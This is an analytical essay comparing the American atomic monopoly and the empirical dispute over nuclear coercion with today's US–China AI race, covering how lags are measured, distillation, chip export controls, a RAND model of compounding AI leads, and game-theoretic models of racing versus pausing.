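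Truman's attitude mattered more than any paper. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. In September he told his secretary of defense that he would nevertheless use it if he had to. Stalin could not have been sure whether he would. Given these statements, Truman might well have used the bomb to save Western Europe, but a threat to use it for Romania was not believable. American officials also felt less urgency than they might have, because most of them expected the Soviet bomb several years later than it came.

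### The case that the monopoly did matter

The strongest case for the monopoly's value is that it may have deterred a Soviet attack and led Washington to make promises it might not otherwise have made. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, too few to stop a Soviet advance across Germany. Yet in April 1949 the United States promised in the North Atlantic Treaty to treat an attack on any of its European allies as an attack on itself. The bomb made that promise look affordable because it threatened an invader with terrible damage without the expense of an army large enough to defeat one.

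The promise had value even if no American bomber ever took off. Western European governments could spend on reconstruction, and the Western powers could found a West German state over Soviet objections. Winston Churchill claimed in March 1949 that only the American bomb had kept the rest of Europe from falling to communism as Czechoslovakia had. If he was right, the monopoly gave the United States a great deal, though mostly security for its allies.

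It is hard to know whether Churchill was right that the bomb kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. The Soviet Union was exhausted after 1945, and there is little evidence that Stalin wanted another war, so he may have stayed out anyway. The later record gives Churchill some support. Beardsley and Asal's *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (2009), a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000, found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Berlin fits both findings, since the monopoly did not prevent the crisis but the Soviet side never fired on the airlift.

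### Do nuclear threats work? The statistical dispute

Four years of one country's diplomacy is a small sample. Political scientists have looked for the same leverage in many more cases and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail in crises against states without nuclear weapons, and that these crises ended sooner. Their data, from the International Crisis Behavior data set, include 79 pairings of states, in 36 crises, in which at least one side had the bomb.

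In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig used the same catalogue but looked at 52 pairings in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more weapons was more likely to win. Kroenig's explanation is that a state that expects to lose less in a nuclear war is willing to let a crisis become more dangerous before it backs down.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) make the opposing case in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, calling nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Their book chapter *Standoffs* (2017) sets out the evidence, a set of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Each combined a demand for a material change with a threat of military force, and the two sides were not already at war.

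Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for other states. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, as the United States did in 1945–1949, the rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in all other cases. After the two researchers adjusted for factors such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces, the estimated chance of success was 29 per cent for a nuclear state and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They claim only that the bomb does not make threats more effective, not that it makes them less effective.

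#### What counts as a success

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Beardsley and Asal count a crisis as a win for a state that gains concessions or makes its opponent drop a demand. By that standard, the United States won in Berlin, because Moscow gave up its attempt to force the Western powers out. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as a success only if the target meets every demand and the state making the threat uses no force.

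The Gulf War shows how much the definition of success matters. In 1990 the United States and Britain demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq refused, and their coalition drove it out in early 1991. In studies of which side came out ahead, this counts as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because the purpose of a threat is to avoid having to fight. Even when they used looser definitions of success, which allowed for partial compliance or up to a hundred deaths on the target's side, they found no advantage for nuclear states.

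#### Which cases enter

The two data sets also contain different kinds of events. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 per cent of the crises in the catalogue used by their opponents involved no coercive threat. One example is the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo, when American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers on a rescue mission. The catalogue lists this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from Moscow.

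Kroenig attacked their data set in turn on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva. He complained that almost nothing in it, including conventional military strength, is clearly related to success, and that some of the statistical models even suggest that weakness helps. He thought this absurd enough to discredit the data. A reader replied that conventional strength reached the usual standard of significance in only one of the 69 models in the appendix, so there was no strange finding to explain. Another reader answered Kroenig's joking reference to Thucydides by pointing out that Athens's threats against the island of Melos had failed, and that Athens then killed the men and enslaved everyone else.

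For the American monopoly, the data sets' coverage is a bigger problem than their coding. Kroenig's 52 pairings leave out every crisis in which only one side had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states contain no American threat before 1961. Their 16 per cent figure comes from later cases, such as the failure to get American hostages out of Iran in 1979. It measures how nuclear states generally fared against opponents without the bomb, but we cannot infer from it whether Truman could have got more from Stalin if he had tried.

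#### Threats that nobody had to make

Washington may have refrained from making threats in some cases in 1945–1949 because it knew they would fail, and in others because the weaker side had already given way. If frightened states concede early, only stubborn ones receive explicit threats.

A made-up example shows how far this could distort the results. Suppose a nuclear state has 100 disputes, and in 60 of them the other side gives way before any threat. The nuclear state makes threats in the remaining 40, and 8 opponents yield. A non-nuclear state also has 100 disputes, but only 25 opponents give way before any threat, and 24 of the remaining 75 yield when threatened. A researcher who counts only threats will find success rates of 20 per cent for the nuclear state and 32 per cent for the non-nuclear state, the same as in the real data. Yet the nuclear state got its way in 68 disputes and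 the non-nuclear state in only 49.

*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds a pattern in crisis data that fits this explanation. Having more weapons is correlated with winning when the two arsenals are similar in size, but not when one is vastly larger. According to the article, a hopelessly outgunned state will concede before a crisis starts unless conceding would threaten its existence, so the few that do enter a crisis are ready to run very high risks.

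Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for distortions of this kind in three ways. They compared what states demanded, and found that nuclear states were less likely to make demands about territory or leadership, the issues that states care about most (51 per cent of their demands, against 72 per cent for other states). They analysed important and less important disputes separately. They also used a model that estimates the chance of a threat being made together with its chance of success. None of these checks revealed a nuclear advantage. They make it unlikely that nuclear states did badly because they asked for more, but they do less to rule out quiet concessions, which leave no threat to record.

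Reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* raised a related problem with the book. Ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their threats may differ from those of other states for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Beardsley, one of the reviewers, also doubted that the choice of which state to call the challenger was always sound, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis.

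In the most recent contribution, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser think that both camps have drawn the wrong conclusions because neither properly accounts for how states get into crises. In their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they point out that the large studies test the effects of owning nuclear weapons, and that hardly any of the cases involve a nuclear threat. They count only ten compellent threats to use nuclear weapons since 1945 and judge three of them plausible successes: those against Japan in 1945 and over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

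They explain the mixed results by whether the target saw the threat coming. A government that enters a crisis knowing that its opponent may threaten it with nuclear weapons has already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the size of the arsenals is a poor predictor of who will win. Japan, by contrast, was already at war when it learned in 1945 that the bomb existed, and had no chance to back out beforehand. The United States could not repeat that surprise. By the time it faced Stalin over Romania or Berlin, he had known about the bomb for years and had planned how to behave.

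### A weapon that is easier to use

The American monopoly is weak evidence about a technology that its owner could use without killing hundreds of thousands of people. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for their results depends on features peculiar to nuclear weapons. A bomb can destroy a disputed city but cannot capture it, and using one would bring sanctions, drive away allies and make new enemies, which few demands would justify. Downes and Glaser note that Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons could give leverage if using them first had much milder consequences for the user. A state that could switch off a rival's power grid for an hour could make small threats, carry them out and repeat them. By Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasoning, such a state should coerce its rivals more successfully than the United States did in the 1940s.

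In their data, however, conventional strength did not reliably help states get their way either, even though conventional weapons are much easier to use than nuclear ones. Even usable force may be a poor way to make others give things up, in which case an easier weapon would add less than its owner hoped. Alternatively, the data may leave out the concessions that strong states get without a threat, as in the made-up example. If so, they cannot prove that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion. A sceptic about nuclear leverage who expects great leverage from a cyber weapon needs to explain why conventional superiority so often failed.

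Besides the horror of using the bomb, the United States faced practical obstacles to exploiting its monopoly in the 1940s. It had too few bombs and bombers, and Moscow could threaten to respond with the Red Army. The leader in a new technology may face similar problems even if using it provokes little horror, because a rival can make counter-threats with older weapons.

The decision not to attack the Soviet Union is a less reliable precedent. It rested partly on the judgement that bombing would not win the war and partly on revulsion at a surprise attack that would kill millions. If the United States could have wrecked the Soviet bomb programme in 1948 without killing anyone, far fewer people in Washington would have objected to doing so.

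## How long a lead lasts

The American atomic monopoly lasted just over four years, from the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists several technology races of this kind by the year in which each country reached the goal. More exact dates for four of them show how much the lags varied:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
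|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Thermonuclear device of any design | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage thermonuclear device | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 37 months |
| Two-stage weapon dropped from an aircraft | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | United States, May 1956 | 6 months |
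| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads, in service | United States, June 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

A *thermonuclear weapon* gets much of its power from fusing light atoms, whereas a simple fission bomb only splits heavy ones. The device the United States tested in 1952 had a yield of about ten megatons, but no aircraft could have carried it, because it weighed more than 70 tonnes and used liquid fuel at about −250 °C. The device the Soviet Union tested in 1953 was small enough for a bomber, but it was about twenty-five times weaker and got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage design, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel, in 1955. It dropped that bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States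 first dropped a two-stage bomb. The United States was therefore nine months ahead if the 1953 device counts as a thermonuclear weapon, three years ahead if only two-stage designs count, and half a year behind if the two-stage bomb must also have been dropped from an aircraft.

A first test also comes well before a usable arsenal. The Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950, so it was no better equipped for atomic war than the United States had been in 1946.

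### How wrong a leader can be about its lead

On 1 July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet test came eight weeks later. An American weather plane collected radioactive debris on 3 September, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave the old dates. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

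The monopoly lasted four years, half as long as it would have if the agency's most probable date had been right. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had expected it to last up to twenty years, partly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the project from Washington, had warned in September 1944 that any country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years.

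A leader that overestimates its lead may put off both using it and bargaining it away. In the ten-year example based on Fearon's model, A knew that B would have the weapon the next year, but in 1949 the American government thought it had several years left when it had a few weeks.

### What helps a rival catch up

As soon as the leader uses or demonstrates the technology, it reveals a valuable secret, which is that the technology works. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force's strategy school, points out that rivals must then decide how to respond. The Soviet bomb project was small until Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin put it under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, and gave it almost unlimited resources. By then the American government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan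 Project that identified the methods of making bomb material that had worked.

Espionage supplied details that the Smyth Report left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and passed information to the Soviet Union throughout. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including how the explosives around the core compressed it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that weapon, on Beria's orders.

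Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet physicists had also been working on their own design, which was lighter than the copied bomb and about twice as powerful. They tested it in September 1951. This suggests that without Fuchs's drawings they would have had a bomb by about 1951, and perhaps sooner if they had not spent time on the copy. A shortage of uranium also held the project back, and Fuchs could not help with that.

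Rivals can also buy a technology or copy it. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied the engine without a licence, and versions of it powered the MiG-15 fighters that shot down American bombers over Korea. The Soviet Union also copied the B-29 bomber after three made emergency landings on its territory in 1944. The copy flew in 1947, less than two years after Stalin ordered it, and could carry a Soviet atomic bomb.

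### What keeps a rival behind

British scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Britain started with more knowledge than the Soviet Union but spent far less. To build a bomb, a country also needs mines, reactors, factories and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't fully write down.

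Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out adoption-capacity theory. As Brow summarises it, how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs keep out poor states, which may look for another way to restore the balance. Even rich states can fail to adopt an innovation that requires organisational change, because an army or navy that is good at the old way of fighting has the most to unlearn.

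Radar illustrates the organisational requirement. Brow notes that the initial designs were all German, yet Britain had the advantage in the air battles of 1940. The British had linked their radar stations to ground observers, telephone lines and control rooms that sent fighters to meet each raid, while Germany had good radar sets but no comparable system for using them. Brow also compares how long three advantages lasted, and finds that radar's was short and that of American stealth aircraft was long. But he adds that a state should expect a shorter lead over a near-equal than over a poor country or a terrorist group, and the United States has used stealth mostly against much weaker opponents.

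Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare two attempts to copy a leader. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete, but Germany had an equivalent in service within three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China had modern industry, plenty of money and, according to American officials, a great deal of stolen design data, but its J-20 did not enter service until about twelve years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli thought the J-20 was still inferior, partly because China had trouble making suitable engines.

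They argue that a modern fighter is hard to copy because it depends on thousands of interacting parts. A spy can steal the drawings, but not the experience of the people who learned why earlier versions failed. This is a reason to expect rivals to catch up slowly rather than never, and China has since fitted its J-20 fighter with Chinese-made engines.

AI is easy to copy in some ways and hard in others. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied the file would have the whole model, including the tacit knowledge built into it. But running the model on a large scale takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are among the hardest products in the world to imitate. Using it well in an army or an economy would also take organisational change.

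### How far ahead the AI leaders are

Most measurements of the lead in AI compare closed models with open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but users can reach a closed model only through its developer. The best closed models are mostly American and the best open-weight ones mostly Chinese, so the gap between them roughly measures the American lead over China. The measure is inexact because Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed and OpenAI has released an open-weight model.

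Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The gap had grown slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability instead and found that the gap had shrunk. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

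A small error in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. The American model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. But GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so if Kimi's true score is 1.6 points lower, it was more than eight months behind. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi's score is about 148 to 159.

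The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and these companies may run them badly. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that covers open models, estimates that the lag has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It criticizes standard tests for giving a model only simple tools and a fixed budget, when developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate software.

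A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026), by the software developer yaroslavvb, measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, which leaves out how far the leader has advanced since. On its index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60. Similarly, Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

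This may be why a later test looks so much worse for the open models. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models, which averaged about 76 per cent. A government hoping for leverage would care more about this gap in ability than about K3's lag, which would matter to defenders because they will soon face whatever the leading models could do some months ago.

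All these comparisons date a model from its release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so its real lead could be longer than outsiders can measure.

### Copying and chip controls

American companies say that competitors catch up partly by copying them. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This is far cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and the copier needs only an ordinary user account. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

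The accusations come from competitors with an interest in tighter controls, and even if they are true, the number of months distillation saves is hard to estimate. Distillation should be more useful for catching up than for overtaking, because the copier can learn only from answers the stronger model has already given. It may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking, which would make sense if American models refuse most requests for working attacks and so leave few examples to copy.

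The American government has tried to lengthen the lead mainly by restricting access to chips, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on certain chip exports to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The bureau then tightened its controls with a rule of 16 November 2026, which aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres to get around limits on buying them, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

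Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far less than the 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's xAI had in a single cluster in 2024. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by splitting its work between them.

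The rule also covers chips already abroad. A foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts renting them to a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the US government thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up elsewhere. The rule also formally abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced and which included controls on exporting model weights. The policy therefore relies on controlling chips, the part of AI that is hardest to copy, while companies are left to secure their own model weights, which are the easiest to copy.

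Chip controls may prolong a lead, but they also give a rival a reason to make its own chips. The Straits Times reports that Chinese companies have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence. Bessent says this is because they are trying to build their own chip industry, in which he thinks they are "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is years behind in chips but months behind in models, so a lead in chips has so far not produced an equally long lead in AI. That doesn't prove the controls have failed, since the gap in models might have been even smaller without them.

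### Could an AI lead grow?

Leads have usually shrunk because followers learn from leaders. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an AI lead would grow instead. His model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, with gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and their stock of chips and data centres. Each gap can shrink as the follower learns, imitates and invests, but feedback loops can also widen it.

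The fastest feedback loop is an *intelligence explosion*, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. In a slower loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, companies that deploy AI widely learn how to improve it, and better AI then has more uses. In the third, the leader earns more from AI and spends some of the extra income on data centres, which let it deploy more AI and earn more again. A shortage of chips can then help the leader, because the poorer bloc can't afford to keep up.

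A simple example of the flywheel shows why a lead can either grow or shrink. Suppose the gaps in quality and use are equal, and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year on its own. Each gap also widens the other. If this effect adds 10 per cent a year, both gaps shrink by 10 per cent a year and halve in about seven years. If it adds 30 per cent, both grow by 10 per cent a year and double in about seven years. The size of the initial lead affects how large the gaps are at any given time, but not whether they grow or shrink.

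Sytsma calls it a *decisive economic advantage* when the feedback is strong enough for the gap to keep growing and the follower can't restore the balance in time. Nobody knows how strong these loops are, so he ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, simulating twenty years in each run. The initial head start ranged from 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs were on course to converge. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower. In the rest, the gap was also growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

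A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment could adjust quickly, 46 per cent of the runs with a three-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62 per cent of those with a two-year head start. But the share of runs that converged stayed near a fifth. If Sytsma is right, we can infer little from the four-month lag in open models about who will be ahead in twenty years, because the lag doesn't measure how strong the feedback is.

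These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for how strongly an AI lead feeds on itself, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma drew this number evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50. Any value above zero means an intelligence explosion, so more than 60 per cent of the runs, or roughly 2,500, began with that assumption. More than three-quarters of these (1,942) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, about one in eighteen, nearly all through reinvestment in hardware. The simulation therefore gives good reason to expect a hundredfold gap if AI strongly accelerates its own progress, and much less reason otherwise, but it doesn't show whether AI will do that. The top of the range also depends on Sytsma's assumption, made for simplicity, that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive imitation.

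He also modelled what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest response combined tight controls on chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its data centres. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Acting earlier worked better, but even an early and forceful response to an intelligence explosion succeeded only about a quarter of the time. A follower may be unable to impose such controls, since the country with the most important chip technology is more likely to be the leader.

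In his summary of the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns against taking DeepSeek's success in 2025 as proof that the race will even out. A country can match its rival's best model and still fall behind in using AI or building data centres. This could also favour China, which has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a huge scale without having the best model.

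The model leaves out several things that could limit a lead. It has no third countries, so a follower can't pool resources with allies or buy AI from a neutral supplier. In the model, AI can replace human workers completely, and its makers never lose control of it. Catching up also doesn't get easier as the gap widens, although in reality a follower usually has more to copy when it is further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up did get easier, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it might still be very large.

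The model also measures income rather than military power, and Sytsma takes no position on how one would turn into the other. A hundredfold gap in income would buy many missiles and drones, but it might bring little leverage over a nuclear-armed state. Fearon gives the example of the United States and North Korea, where the gap between the two economies is already roughly a thousandfold.

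## Why rivals race when racing endangers both

American AI developers are only months ahead of their Chinese rivals. In many formal models of technology races, a close contest like this is the most dangerous kind, because each side can hope to win by taking fewer precautions. The models show which beliefs would make racing sensible and how far those beliefs would have to change before racing became foolish, though they can't prove that states will behave this way.

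### Cutting corners to win

Most later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

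A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity has the same role here as the winner's advantage, W, in other models.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just below s − 0.3. Winning is then worth about s − 0.3 to the laggard, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. With e = 1, losing is worth nothing, so the laggard will undercut any leader whose safety is above 0.3. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, and the race has a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster. With e = 0.5, the leader can stop at 0.6, because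 the laggard would have to drop to 0.3 to overtake it, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is only just ahead takes almost no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. For two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

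| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

More knowledge of capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's capability as well, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent even if no team knows any capability, including its own.

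AI companies publish test results for each new model, so their race is closest to the bottom row.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds *decisiveness*, m, which measures how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A state that scores 0.3 more than its rival wins 57 per cent of the time at m = 1, 82 per cent at m = 5 and almost always at m = 20. When m is close to zero, the race is nearly a coin toss whatever the scores, so neither state has a reason to give up safety. The danger generally rises with m.

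In the main example, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in more decisive races, with m above about 6. In less decisive races it is safer, because states that are far apart find this out and stop competing so hard, and this outweighs the harm done when close rivals discover how close they are. So a government might reasonably want openness in the early years of a technology and fear it near the end of the race.

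The race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the country had begun to spend heavily and keep its work secret. The AI race may also be becoming more decisive, if developers can predict how much a model will improve when they spend more on training it.

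Two further results bear on AI. The danger grows if the loser of the race can also cause a disaster, because a state's own precautions then protect it less. A state that cares a great deal about avoiding disaster will still take fewer precautions when its rival cares less.

In both models, everyone races, and each side chooses only how carefully. Both also assume that a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction is unlikely to accept that.

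### Whether to race at all

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, drop both assumptions. Two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose between racing to ASI and pausing. Four variables describe their situation:

- Δ is the capability gap between them, with 0 meaning parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
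- C is the cost of losing control of ASI, compared with a safe win worth 1. It can be any size.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. The higher it is, the more luck matters.

A state that pauses has safety s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

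If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity (exp(x) is about 2.718 to the power x). Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where the boost B is (1 − s)/σ. With σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times, so a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

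The expected payoff to state i, when its rival is state j, is:

(chance that i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (chance that j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracket is i's expected payoff from winning the race, given that it may lose control. The second is its expected payoff from losing the race. If j wins safely, i gets 1 − W. If j loses control, i suffers the same harm C as if it had lost control itself, because the catastrophe is ruinous for both.

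These are a state's payoffs at parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, for three values of C:

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At C = 1 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. At C = 3 they are in a trust dilemma, because racing is better only if the rival races. At C = 10 pausing is better even if the rival races.

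#### The two thresholds

The game changes at two values of C. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does better to pause as well once C exceeds

W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better to pause only once C exceeds

sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

At parity, L is one half, and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. They separate three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption (below 1.6), both states race. In Trust (between 1.6 and 8.9), both may pause or both may race. In Safe Harmony (above 8.9), both pause.

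In the Trust world, a state needs less confidence in its rival as C rises. At C = 2 it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 48 per cent at C = 3 and 13 per cent at C = 6. The pattern is reversed in the simple stag hunt because disaster there struck only the side that held back, whereas here it strikes both sides and a state that joins the race makes it more likely.

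Changing the other assumptions moves both thresholds:

| At parity, s = 0.85 | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing pays even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 halves the first threshold, so states would agree to pause at a much lower estimate of the danger. But it leaves a wide band, from 0.8 to 5.9, in which they will pause only if they trust each other. Greater uncertainty narrows that band far more, but governments probably have less influence over uncertainty, since it depends on how hard it is to build ASI.

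#### A laggard's temptation

The fourth world, Subversion, can arise only when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1). It will pause once C is above 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because racing against a front-runner that pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between these values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

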